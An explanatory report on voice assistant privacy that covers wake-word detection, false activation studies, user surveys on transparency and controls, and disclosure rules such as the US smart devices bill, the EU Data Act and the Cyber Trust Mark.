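# Transparency remedies for voice assistant privacy: disclosure, listening indicators and what users want

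## What does a voice assistant record, and how much of that can its owner see?

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as to play a song or set a timer. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Google's newer Gemini for Home are among the best known. Voice assistants run on phones, televisions and watches, but much of the privacy debate is about smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with a built-in voice assistant and microphones that stay on. Amazon released the first Echo speaker in 2014, and by 2019 it had reported selling over 100 million Alexa devices in total.

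A voice assistant's microphone stays on in a kitchen or bedroom, and many owners don't know when the device sends sound out of the room. Some remedies try to show them, with a summary of data practices on the box, an explanation during installation, a light that comes on when the device sends sound, or controls that people can find and trust. When a manufacturer builds this into the product instead of leaving it to a privacy policy, it is usually called transparency by design. What these remedies can show depends on what the device does with a request.

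### One request, step by step

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account of how a smart speaker works internally in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. They took control of the software on a first-generation Echo, extracted its encryption keys and read the traffic between the speaker and Amazon. The Echo ran software from October 2019, so specific figures may have changed since, but Amazon's and Google's current help pages describe much the same sequence.

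A voice assistant's microphones are on before anyone makes a request. The speaker compares incoming sound, on the device, with a model of its wake word, the phrase (such as "Alexa") that starts a request. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and the comparison used about half of the processor's time. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes an equivalent standby mode, in which the speaker processes snippets of a few seconds and does not send or save them unless it detects an activation. The light is off during this stage, so the owner sees no sign that the microphone is working.

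The comparison produces a score between 0 and 1. On the Echo that the team examined, a score above 0.57 counted as the wake word, or above 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call. A score between 0.1 and the threshold was a near miss, and the speaker did not turn on its light or send audio. The manufacturer sets the threshold, and a lower one catches more real requests but also causes more accidental recordings. Google has let owners adjust the sensitivity of its speakers since April 2020.

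Once the score passes the threshold, the Echo turns on its light and streams the sound to Amazon. The stream includes about half a second from before the wake word, so recording starts slightly before the light comes on. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives the figure as "a fraction of a second". Amazon's servers, which have more computing power than the speaker, then check for the wake word again. If they do not find it, they signal the speaker to stop streaming, and the light goes out a second or two after it came on. If they find it, they transcribe the request and send back an answer as an audio file. The speaker stops streaming when the answer begins to play, but the light stays on until the answer ends.

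Once the light goes off, owners have to open an app to see what was recorded. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, they can play back each recording in the Alexa history and see the transcript and the reply. They can delete these records, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. Deletion leaves some things in place, including records of the actions Alexa took and any software Amazon has already trained on the data.

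Google keeps no audio from its Assistant by default, but it may use the text of requests to personalise advertising, depending on the owner's settings. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* explains that if the owner has turned on both Voice Match, which recognises individual voices, and a setting called Home History, Gemini for Home by default saves queries for 18 months and uses them to train generative AI models. In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple was the only one of four companies that gave people no access to their own recordings, although it would delete them on request.

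It is hardest for owners to see what the company does with a recording. Amazon has people review what it calls an "extremely small sample" of interactions to correct the software, and it lets owners manage this use of their recordings. Its account of the process mentions no way to find out whether a reviewer heard a particular recording. The Echo also sent Amazon data other than recordings. It held 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current Amazon commercials, so that an advertisement could not wake it, and it periodically reported which of them it had matched. Schönherr and colleagues pointed out that Amazon could use these reports to build profiles of people's viewing. A light that tracks audio streaming does not show when these reports are sent.

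Public debate tends to use "listening" for four separate steps. A device listens when its microphone is on and it is checking for its wake word. It records when it captures a stretch of sound, and sends when it uploads that sound to the company's servers. The company keeps the sound if it stores it after answering. These steps don't always happen together. An Echo that loses its internet connection can still carry out a few simple requests, such as switching on a light, and it uploads the recording when the connection returns. Google Assistant in its default setting sends audio without keeping it. An Amazon witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, distinguished these steps quite carefully, but the company's publicity is less precise. On its European site, Amazon tells customers that the blue light "glows when the device is listening", although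 the microphone is already on before the light glows.

The same confusion surrounded a change that Amazon made on 28 March 2025. Reid (2025) explains in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* that Alexa devices have since sent all their recordings to the cloud for processing, and that owners who choose not to save recordings lose personalisation features. Recordings still begin at the wake word or the press of a button, but a hurried reader could take the change to mean that Amazon receives every sound in the house.

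### False activations

A device can also start recording when it mistakes another sound for the wake word. Amazon calls this a "false wake"; the general term used here is false activation. Even a short recording made this way matters, because the people in the room were not talking to the device. They may include bystanders, meaning anyone within range of the microphone who did not buy or set up the device.

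Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often smart speakers activate without their wake word being spoken. They put seven speakers, running four different voice assistants, in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television at roughly the volume of conversation. The twelve drama and comedy series contained just over a million words of dialogue. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded the speakers' lights, a router logged their traffic, and for Amazon and Google devices the researchers also checked the activity log in the cloud. They counted a false activation when the light came on and the subtitles around that moment did not contain the wake word.

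In the American laboratory, a Harman Kardon speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had the most false activations, with 54, or about one for every two and a half hours of television. An Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53 and Apple's HomePod 51. The abstract's much higher figure of 0.95 an hour is for one Echo Dot during one series, the teen drama *Riverdale*. The median false activation lasted 4 seconds at most, judging by how long the light stayed on, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough for a few sentences of a private conversation. When the team replayed the same scenes, most of the false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so an owner would have trouble learning which words to avoid.

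Older figures from the same project still circulate. Fortune (2020) reported preliminary figures of 1.5 to 19 activations a day, with recordings of up to 43 seconds, which Dubois and colleagues have since replaced with their published results. Consumer Reports described an even earlier trial, in which four Echo speakers produced a total of 63 false activations in about 21 hours of audiobooks.

Schönherr and colleagues ran a larger test on eleven speakers from eight manufacturers. They taped light sensors over the indicator lights, shut the speakers in a soundproof chamber and played thirteen 24-hour blocks of television, news and recorded speech, each twice. They then replayed every scene that seemed to have activated a speaker by mistake ten times, and two reviewers confirmed that nobody in it had said the wake word.

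| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours of audio | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

"A lesson" woke Alexa, "OK, cool" woke Google's speaker and "a city" woke Siri. Six hours of noise without speech woke nothing.

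The two studies found false activations on a similar general scale but ranked the devices differently. The HomePod was among the worst devices in one and the best in the other, while "Alexa" was among the Amazon wake words with fewer false activations in one and had the most in the other. Part of the difference probably comes from how they counted. Schönherr and colleagues excluded related words such as "Alexander" and kept only scenes that woke the speaker again on replay, whereas Dubois and colleagues counted one-off errors and would have treated "Alexandria" as a false activation. Neither set of results is much use for choosing a brand. Both studies also tested speakers beside a television playing constant speech, which is a harsher setting than most homes.

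How much audio a speaker uploads after a false activation depends on the second check, which runs in the cloud. For most wake words, this check let through about half of the false activations that Schönherr and colleagues had found, and the speaker could then upload 10 seconds or more of audio. When the check caught the mistake, the speaker had already sent a second or two. Microsoft's check stopped all but 8 of Cortana's nearly 200 false activations, so the Cortana speaker probably sent rather little audio even though it woke by mistake most often.

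An owner who watched the light and later read the log would have caught nearly all of these false activations. Dubois and colleagues found that lights and cloud logs agreed in at least 96% of cases on Amazon and Google devices. Four false activations lit the speaker but left no entry in the log, and in three of those the network traffic suggested an upload. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload near misses with its light off. Fortune found every command in one Google Home's history, but some had no audio attached.

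There is also evidence from homes, because Alexa marks recordings that it judges unintended or could not understand. *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that counts these marks, and seven Alexa owners reported their totals. The marked share ranged from 6% to 25% per person and was 19% overall (10,009 of 51,902 records). Some of these must be real requests that Alexa failed to understand, so 19% overestimates false activations. The total still shows how many marked recordings had accumulated unseen. Nine of the ten people the researchers interviewed were surprised by what they found.

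Voice assistants still activate by mistake, years after the 2020 tests. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), researchers used computers to generate words that sound like wake words, and the best of them woke Alexa, Google and Siri devices every time. That experiment tested deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how often devices wake by mistake in ordinary use. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) still treats false activation as unsolved and proposes software that learns from how people react after a mistake.

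Voice assistants increasingly record without requiring a wake word each time. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for customers who join Alexa+, the newer version of its assistant, so they can continue a conversation without repeating "Alexa". Amazon concedes that the device may treat a remark to somebody else in the room as a request. The mode stays on if the customer later leaves Alexa+. Google's speakers have a similar feature, Gemini Live (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and some watches and glasses record without any wake word. The laboratory rates from 2020 do not cover these features.

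### The 2019 reports of staff listening

In 2019 the public learned that voice assistants did more with recordings than their owners could see. In April it emerged that Amazon employees could listen to Alexa recordings. US Senator Chris Coons then asked the company how long it kept them, and TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes* reported its reply that it could keep recordings indefinitely and in some cases shared them with third parties. Other companies had sent recordings, some containing private and intimate exchanges, to outside contractors for transcription. The Verge's *Amazon will let you opt out of human review of Alexa recordings* reported that by early August Google and Apple had paused human review under pressure from the European Union, while Amazon continued it and offered a clearer way to opt out.

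Companies used human reviewers because speech software improves when people correct samples of its work. But nothing on the device or in the recording history had told customers that a person might listen to their recordings. False activations made this worse, because a reviewer could hear people who had never spoken to the device. Lawsuits over such recordings followed.

### Where a remedy can act

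A remedy can reach people at four points, including before purchase and during installation. Before purchase, a privacy label (a short standard summary of a product's data practices) can show a shopper how long the company keeps recordings. During installation, a setup notice can explain the wake word and let the owner choose whether recordings are saved and reviewed, just as defaults such as Google's 18 months take effect.

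During use, a listening indicator (a light, sound or on-screen sign) can show that the device is sending audio, and a mute control can stop it. A hardware mute uses a circuit to cut the microphone's power or signal, which is how Amazon describes the button on its Echo speakers. A software mute works only if the device's software carries out the instruction to stop. Afterwards, the owner can see what the company has kept on a history page and delete some of it. Most of this helps bystanders very little, because a visitor may notice the light but will rarely have seen the box, gone through the installation or had access to the account.

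People can notice a transparency measure without it protecting their privacy. A privacy outcome is a change in what the device records, how long the company keeps it or who receives it. Changes in knowledge, concern or trust are worth measuring too, but they can occur without any privacy outcome. When Le and colleagues showed 100 people an example of an accidentally recorded conversation, the share who thought a review option necessary rose from 83% to 92%, but this did not shorten any recordings or get them deleted sooner. The check in Amazon's cloud, by contrast, cuts false activations short even for owners who have never heard of it. Publicity can also increase while privacy decreases. *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (Paul, 2025) reports that ten days before the change of March 2025, Amazon publicly defended its plans and pointed out that customers could still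 choose not to save their recordings. The recordings went to Amazon's servers regardless of that choice.

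## What do users say they want?

Users were already asking for more openness about smart speakers in 2017. *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017) reports a survey of 51 STEM students on a university campus. Forty-five were men, 49 were between 18 and 20, and all but one had an Amazon Echo at home. The students rated their privacy concern from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked whether they knew that the device was always on and listening for its wake word, told those who did not, and asked for the rating again.

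Ten of the 51 students (19.6%) had not known about the listening. About five of them became more concerned, some much more, for example going from 2 to 5. These students had not known about the mute button either, and some suggested that companies should tell users such things "upfront". The request to be told about listening at the start therefore came from at most five people, who had just learned something unwelcome about a device in their own home.

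The researchers go much further in their conclusion, writing that "most of the respondents" thought transparency could address the privacy issues. They give no count for this, and the answers probably came from the last question, which asked for ideas for changing the product to respect privacy. Another of their figures is unreliable. The introduction gives 68.63% as the share worried about hacking, but the results give 16% for hacking and 68.63% for privacy concerns of any kind. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the rise in concern may come from answering the same question twice. The survey is decent evidence that some technically minded owners lacked a basic fact about their speaker and wanted to know it, but not of how common that wish is.

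Four later studies are larger or more detailed. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, had 17 users keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a smart speaker and decided against it. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, built a browser extension that showed each owner five randomly chosen recordings from their own stored history, with questions about each. Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt (2024), in *Alexa, How Do You Protect My Privacy?*, surveyed German owners, using quotas for age, gender and education. Haney, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions*, surveyed 401 smart-home users for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each respondent answered about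 only one type of device, so the results on voice assistants come from 79 people.

| Study | Fieldwork | Who answered about voice assistants | How privacy came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikonda and colleagues | 2017 or earlier | 51 students | Students rated their concern before and after hearing about always-on listening |
| Lau and colleagues | July–August 2017 | 17 users, 17 non-users | Recruitment did not mention it; interviewers raised it if the participant had not |
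| Malkin and colleagues | February 2019 | 116 US owners | No direct mention until the end of the survey |
| Haney and colleagues | February 2022 | 79 US users | Direct questions about security and privacy |
| Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt | August 2022 | 1,103 German owners | Agreement with statements about privacy settings |

The NIST report is dated December 2025, but the users' answers in it are nearly four years older. All five studies took place before Alexa+ and before Amazon began sending every recording to its servers.

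### Knowing when the device listens

Most people now seem to know that the microphone stays on. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers and found that users understood constant listening well, but were much less sure when a device stores a recording and what the company does with it afterwards.

Knowing that a device is always listening does not make people comfortable with it. *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (Media Confidential, 2022) reports that 47% of owners in 2022 agreed it bothered them that their device was always listening, up from 38% in 2017. The figures come from the Smart Audio Report, a US survey by National Public Media and Edison Research.

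Users worry about being recorded, but it is usually researchers who propose a listening indicator in response. In the focus groups described in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), one young person asked how anybody could know that a device they had not switched on was not still recording. Another worried about whether the company saved their voice somewhere. The researchers concluded that devices need clear hardware indicators, retention periods in plain language, visible confirmation of deletions and an explanation during setup. That is a reasonable reading, but in these remarks the participants expressed doubt and did not ask for a light or a setup screen. Lau and colleagues also recommend that a speaker explain its data practices aloud during setup and over the following days, but this isn't among the wishes they report from users.

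Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt let 1,103 smart speaker owners describe missing privacy features, and 35 did so. None of the 35 asked for better lights. Eight of their suggestions concerned transparency. Four people wanted a reminder before the company deleted data. The others wanted a periodic data report, an alert when an unknown device tried to interact with the speaker, an alert when someone accessed personal data, and an app that tells guests there is a smart speaker nearby, which was the only one of the eight meant for bystanders.

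Users' actions and concerns show a few signs of demand for listening indicators. One of the 116 owners surveyed by Malkin and colleagues had turned on a beep that sounds when a Google speaker starts listening. Of the owners, 28.3% had had privacy concerns about their device, often because of false activations. But six of the 17 users in Lau's study reported false activations and found them funny.

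### Knowing what is kept

Owners know less about storage than about listening. When Malkin and colleagues asked what happens to the audio after a request, 48.3% correctly answered that the company kept it indefinitely, which was the default at the time. Another 41.4% thought the company saved it only temporarily, 4.3% thought it saved nothing and 6% were unsure. Fifty-six percent did not know about the web page where they could review their recordings.

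In Germany three and a half years later, only 14% gave the answer that Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt counted as correct, which was again "indefinitely". The share who were right was probably higher. Some owners had set a shorter period by 2022, so "3 months" was the right answer for them, and Google had reportedly stopped saving audio by default in 2019. Only 29% knew where their brand of speaker processed requests, and 24% said they did not know.

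Awareness of privacy controls varies a lot between studies. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites a 2019 study in which 26.8% of users did not know they could delete their device history. In Malkin's sample, only 28 of 116 people knew this, so about three quarters did not. Nearly all of Lau's 17 users knew about the log of recordings, but only two thought of it as a way to protect their privacy. All these samples show a gap in what users know about their controls, but no single percentage reliably measures its size.

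Users who know little about a speaker's data practices do not necessarily want to learn more. In Lau's interviews, the two users who asked for more openness about data were comfortable with their own speakers and wanted it for more sceptical people. One of them said the company should tell people exactly what it records and how long it stores the recordings, and give them "some verification that they're actually deleting it". Verification goes beyond disclosure because someone outside the company would have to check. Five other users deliberately avoided thinking about privacy, and one of them said she was "afraid to dig too much into it".

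The best large-scale evidence that users want transparency comes from the German survey. When owners rated possible new features, their favourite was information about what personal details can be derived from an audio recording, ahead of a private mode that stores nothing and a voice command for muting. A voice can reveal a person's health, for instance, as well as what they asked for. A notice that gives only the retention period would not tell users this.

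Lin and Parkin (2021), in *Transferability of Privacy-related Behaviours to Shared Smart Home Assistant Devices*, asked 97 British users which adjectives described their device. More than 80 chose "easy to use" and 7 chose "transparent", though leaving out "transparent" isn't a complaint. Only 48 thought they knew where to find the privacy settings.

Across all types of device, participants in the NIST survey preferred to get such information from manufacturers' websites and product packaging, and they wanted more from retailers and less from social media, friends and family. They would most trust a security and privacy label from the manufacturer or a non-profit organisation, and they trusted labels from the US government and other for-profit companies least. Their trust in the manufacturer is slightly odd, since the label describes its own conduct, but they also thought manufacturers should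 take more responsibility than they do now.

### Controls that work

Many of the wishes in these studies are for features that let users act, and only partly for information. The German owners rated muting the speaker the most important of eight existing or possible privacy settings, followed by managing which personal information third-party apps could use. Of the 35 free-text suggestions, 27 concerned deletion, control or checking who is speaking. People asked to choose their own wake words, approve recordings manually, and delete everything with a single voice command.

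Lau's interviews show why existing controls don't satisfy people. Eleven of the 17 users knew about the mute button, but only two used it. One of those two used it mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker, and both doubted that it worked. "I don't really trust it to stop recording," one said. Nine users first thought of unplugging the speaker to stop it listening. Four pointed out that pressing a button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device. Two who came across the button during the interview thought it turned off the speaker's sound, as on a television remote, and not its microphone.

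Better explanation would help with that last problem, and also with the 32% of German owners who said they did not use privacy settings because they did not know the settings existed. It wouldn't make a mute button easier to reach, and whether people believe the button works is a question for experiments. Voice commands would be more convenient, and users in Lau's study suggested muting for a set number of hours, after which the speaker would start listening again. But a speaker that can turn its own microphone back on has only a software mute, so one design can't easily give users both the convenience they want and proof that the microphone is off.

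Owners of voice assistants feel less in control of their privacy than owners of other smart devices. In the NIST survey, 37% of the 79 voice assistant owners felt able to protect their privacy when using the device, significantly fewer than for smart lights, thermostats, sensors or security devices. Only 39% thought the device protected their privacy, compared with 70% for security devices such as video doorbells. With only 79 people, the voice assistant percentages could each be off by about 11 points, but the gaps between device types are large enough that the ranking is probably right. However, the level of concern did not differ significantly between types of device.

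### Having less collected

Users also want things other than transparency, such as limits on how long companies keep recordings. Malkin and colleagues asked participants how long the company should keep theirs. About a quarter (25.8%) accepted the policy at the time, which was to keep recordings until the owner deleted them, and another 9.5% would leave it to the company. Nearly two thirds wanted deletion after a fixed period. The periods they named ranged from one hour to two years, with a median of 28 days. When Google announced automatic deletion later in 2019, the shortest period it offered was three months, and 49.1% of participants had chosen a shorter one.

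Their answers about particular recordings were consistent with this. Participants found it acceptable for the company to keep 90.8% of the recordings for a week and 57.7% for a year, but found permanent storage unacceptable for 47.4%. They also cared who used the recordings and why. For 31.3% of the recordings, they objected to a human employee checking quality, about twice the share for which they objected to a computer program doing so. They gave these answers in February 2019, two months before the public learned that Amazon employees listened to recordings. They found it unacceptable for the company to use 48.7% of the recordings for advertising, and for other companies to use 64.6%.

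The German owners preferred to keep their data on the device. Of the options for where it should go, they rated processing recordings and transcripts only on the speaker highest, followed by storing them only there. Their second favourite among possible new features was a private mode, which is meant to leave no data behind. Several of Lau's users also asked for such a mode and compared it to the private window in a web browser.

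These wishes are for privacy outcomes, and a company could clearly disclose indefinite storage without meeting any of them. Disclosure could help indirectly if it leads owners to change a setting or embarrasses a company into changing a default.

Users differ on whether they would delete recordings of children. In Malkin's survey, 13.5% of those who would delete a recording gave a child's voice as a reason, and some parents and grandparents were upset to hear the child. The German owners put children last of five categories of recording they would delete, behind financial matters, false activations, personal preferences and guests. One of Lau's users wanted to keep recordings of children and compared them to baby pictures. The way the question was asked may explain part of the difference, since Malkin's participants were listening to an actual recording and the Germans were ticking a box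 for a category.

### How the questions shape the answers

People tend to say yes when asked whether they want more privacy with no trade-off. Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt asked owners to agree or disagree with statements such as "It is important for me to have the option to...", each completed with a different setting, and owners rated every setting as important. Such ratings are useful for ranking the options but are weak evidence of how strongly people want any of them. The 35 people who wrote in a suggestion make up 3% of the sample. That figure underestimates demand, because many people skip open questions, but it is far below the majorities in the rated lists.

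Interview questions can also assume the worry they are meant to detect. The interview guide in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes, includes the question "How would you prevent your smart speaker from listening to your conversation?" A participant who had never wanted to prevent it may still suggest a way.

Estimates of how many owners worry about privacy depend heavily on how the question is worded. Malkin and colleagues asked at the end of their survey whether owners had ever had privacy concerns about their device, and 28.3% said yes. *Smart Speaker Owners Are Uncertain if Personalization is Worth Sharing Data* (2019) reports that 54% of owners in a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, were concerned about how much data their speaker collected. In the NIST survey, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about privacy. The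 years and samples also differ, so wording can't account for the whole range, but the lowest figure comes from the study that took the most care not to bring up privacy.

Pew's survey also shows how mentioning a drawback can change people's answers. Pew asked different groups of smart speaker owners about better personalisation, and worded the question differently for each. In one group, 42% wanted their speaker to take more account of their interests, according to Radio Online's *Study 25% of Americans Have a Smart Speaker in the Home*. Fewer wanted this when the question added that it would mean collecting more data, according to the Carnegie Mellon page. Few of the questions about transparency or control mention a drawback, such as a slower answer, a higher price or an extra five minutes of setup.

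### What owners do with the choices they have

In Malkin's survey, 77.8% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. Of the 28 people who knew they could delete recordings, 19 had never done so, 8 had done so occasionally and one did so regularly. Malkin and colleagues warn that people may overestimate what they would do. Automatic deletion is also far less work than going through a log, and the median owner in the study had 1,850 recordings.

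In March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that let an Echo process requests on the device and send no audio to the cloud, which is close to what the German owners rated so highly. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers had used it. But AJC, the website of an Atlanta newspaper, reported that it worked on only three Echo models, and critics quoted by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025) said that Amazon had buried the setting in menus and hardly publicised it. If Amazon counted all its Echo customers, most of them could not have turned the setting on. Almost nobody found and chose the option, but that does not establish that few people care, because it is unknown how many would have chosen it at setup with a plain explanation.

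People may also leave a control unused because they have given up on privacy, as several users told Lau and colleagues. One said of privacy, "I wish we did, but I guess I've come to understand" that its loss is part of life. Two had once tried to protect their data but stopped because avoiding the big companies took too much time. None of the 17 users recorded any attempt to protect their privacy in a week of diary entries, although in interviews several described controls they would like. Non-use is therefore weak evidence that people don't want privacy, though those who say they want it may not act on that wish.

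### People outside the samples

Most of these studies asked only device owners, and someone who finds an always-on microphone unacceptable is unlikely to have bought one. *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020) reports a survey in which 33% of US adults gave worries about recording as a top reason for not buying a smart speaker, more than twice the share in 2018. Owner surveys miss these people and so probably understate concern in the whole population. Malkin and colleagues also lost some cautious owners because participants had to install an unfamiliar browser extension.

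The samples also over-represent people who set up the device. Malkin and colleagues surveyed only people who controlled the account, and in the NIST survey 58% were responsible for installing and troubleshooting their devices. Two of Lau's 17 users had a speaker that their partner had set up, and neither knew about the mute button. The samples include hardly any visitors. In the review by Seymour and colleagues, 94% of the 85 papers with participants drew them wholly or mostly from North America and Europe. German answers on storage and settings resembled earlier American and British ones, but that doesn't tell us much about the rest of the world.

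Lau's non-users are the best source on whether transparency would persuade people who have avoided voice assistants. Eight of the 17 had privacy reasons, but that share does not generalise to the population because the researchers excluded anyone who had decided mainly on price. One of the eight said it would be nice to see the log of recordings but "it still wouldn't change my mind". Another thought a company's published terms meant little, since the company could change them at any time. Seymour and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that signals such as a mute light may never convince people who distrust the manufacturer, because those people cannot check them. Seymour's team expects more from local processing, open-source software and external devices that limit what a speaker can collect. A third non-user was more open to persuasion, saying that if Google or Amazon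 were honest about what they did with the data, "maybe" that would be enough.

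## What can be disclosed before purchase, and does it affect what people buy?

Some households have had a microphone without knowing it was there. Google's Nest Secure was a home alarm system with a tabletop hub, the Nest Guard. On 4 February 2019 Google announced that the hub could now run Google Assistant, so it had contained a microphone all along. Telford reported in the Washington Post that the system had been on sale for 18 months by then. According to 9to5Google, the original store listing mentioned motion, proximity and tamper detection but no microphone.

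Google said it had never meant the microphone to be a secret and called the omission "an error on our part" (Fortune, 2019). It said the microphone was off by default and was there for possible future features, such as detecting breaking glass. Fortune's *Privacy Group to FTC Divest Google of Nest Over Hidden Mic* (2019) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to make Google sell Nest and give up data wrongfully obtained from its customers.

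If Google's account is right, the Nest Guard recorded nobody during those 18 months. But its buyers had no chance to decide whether they wanted a microphone in the house, and a single software update was then enough to turn the alarm into a voice assistant. Buyers could have learned about the microphone only from a list of the hardware, because a description of what the product did on the day of sale would have left it out.

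### The US bill on hidden microphones

A US Senate committee received a bill on undisclosed microphones in September 2019 (LegiList, 2019), seven months after Google's announcement. Its current successors are H.R. 859 in the House of Representatives and S. 28 in the Senate, both called the *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (U.S. Congress). Their only provision would require manufacturers to disclose, "clearly and conspicuously and prior to purchase", whether a device contains a camera or microphone. It applies to consumer products that can connect to the internet, even if the camera or microphone is switched off, so it would have covered the Nest Guard.

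The exemptions cover phones, laptops, tablets, anything marketed specifically as a camera, microphone or telecommunications device, and "any device that a consumer would reasonably expect to have a microphone or camera". A last exemption refers to accessibility provisions in US communications law that deal with calling and messaging equipment and with devices that play video, so it may also cover many televisions.

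The FTC would treat a breach of the duty as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. It could therefore seek a fine for a knowing first breach, which it usually can't do in an ordinary deception case. The bill gives buyers no right to sue. Within 180 days of the law taking effect, the FTC would have to publish nonbinding guidance on clear disclosure, including the use of pictures. The duty would apply only to devices made more than 180 days after that guidance, so shoppers might wait about a year to see any change.

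The bill would do little for buyers of smart speakers. Its exemption for expected microphones probably covers the Amazon Echo and Google Nest speakers, since someone who buys a voice-controlled speaker surely expects it to have a microphone. The exemption could also cover more products over time. As voice assistants become more common in refrigerators and thermostats, manufacturers could argue more plausibly that buyers expect microphones in those too.

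Even for a covered device, the manufacturer would have to disclose only that it has a microphone, not what starts a recording, where the sound goes or how long the company keeps it. This falls short of what Senator Ted Cruz, one of the sponsors, promised when he introduced an earlier version in 2023. He said in a statement reported by MeriTalk that Americans should know "whether their virtual assistant is transmitting audio recordings" of private family conversations.

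Most manufacturers may already meet the standard. *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's report on S. 28, includes a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. Industry sources told the office that most manufacturers already disclose microphones and cameras on the packaging or in advertising. The office expected the FTC to need three or four staff, at a total cost of $4 million up to 2030, and expected almost nothing in fines. The committee wrote that the bill would have "a positive impact on individual privacy" because it would give consumers transparency, which treats knowing about a microphone or camera as a privacy benefit. The bill could improve privacy if it led a shopper to choose a refrigerator without a microphone, but it would not change what any device records.

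The bill has wide support but has probably not become law. The House passed H.R. 859 on 29 April 2025 with 415 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025), and the Senate placed it on its calendar the next day. S. 28 had reached the calendar two days earlier, and LegiScan's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025) still listed that as its latest status in August 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate first acts on one of them or adds its text to another bill.

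A bill requiring disclosure of hidden microphones and cameras in smart devices does not appear to have become law, although one official document suggests that it did. An undated Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Smart Devices, Appliances with Hidden Microphones, Cameras Must Be Disclosed to Consumers*, announced that the Senate had passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill and that it was on its way to the President. The release names Maria Cantwell as the committee's chair and Cruz as its senior Republican, which dates it to 2023 or 2024. But Cruz and Cantwell introduced the bill again in January 2025. The committee's report that April lists the versions from 2023, including one that passed the House by 406 votes to 12, but does not mention enactment. Most likely, Congress dropped the text from the final defence bill and the release was premature.

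### What EU sellers must tell buyers

The European Union already requires much more. Its Data Act, a regulation adopted in 2023 that has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people rights over the data their connected products generate. Article 3 sets out what they must be told before they sign a contract.

Before a sale, rental or lease, the seller must explain what type of data the product can generate, in what format and roughly how much. The seller must also say whether the product can generate data continuously and in real time, whether it can store data on the device or on a remote server, how long the data is meant to be kept, and how the user can retrieve or erase it. The provider of any service that comes with the product, such as the software behind an app, must identify who will hold the data, what they expect to use it for and whether they intend to let third parties use it.

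A shopper who read these disclosures would learn more about a smart speaker than they would from those in the US bill, including the retention period. But the regulation mainly governs access to data and was not written to address eavesdropping. It covers voice assistants where they interact with a connected product, for example when someone tells a lamp to switch on. Its preamble excludes assistant data unrelated to such use and content that a user records or plays, so it is unclear how fully a seller must describe stored speech. The EU's general data protection law applies to the recordings in any case.

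Buyers may also miss the information, because the preamble allows a seller to provide it through a stable web address or a QR code instead of on the box or beside the price. The duty falls on the seller, who may be an ordinary shop that knows only what the manufacturer has told it about the product.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has chosen a voluntary security label for connected products, the Cyber Trust Mark. It is a shield logo with a QR code, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, runs the scheme. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) sets up the scheme for wireless consumer products, which would include smart speakers. Manufacturers that use the logo must meet the scheme's requirements.

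No product carried the mark in late 2026, almost two years after the White House (2025) announced its launch. The FCC had picked UL Solutions, a product-testing company, as lead administrator, but paused the scheme in June 2025 because it was worried about the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, 2026). UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected devices (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

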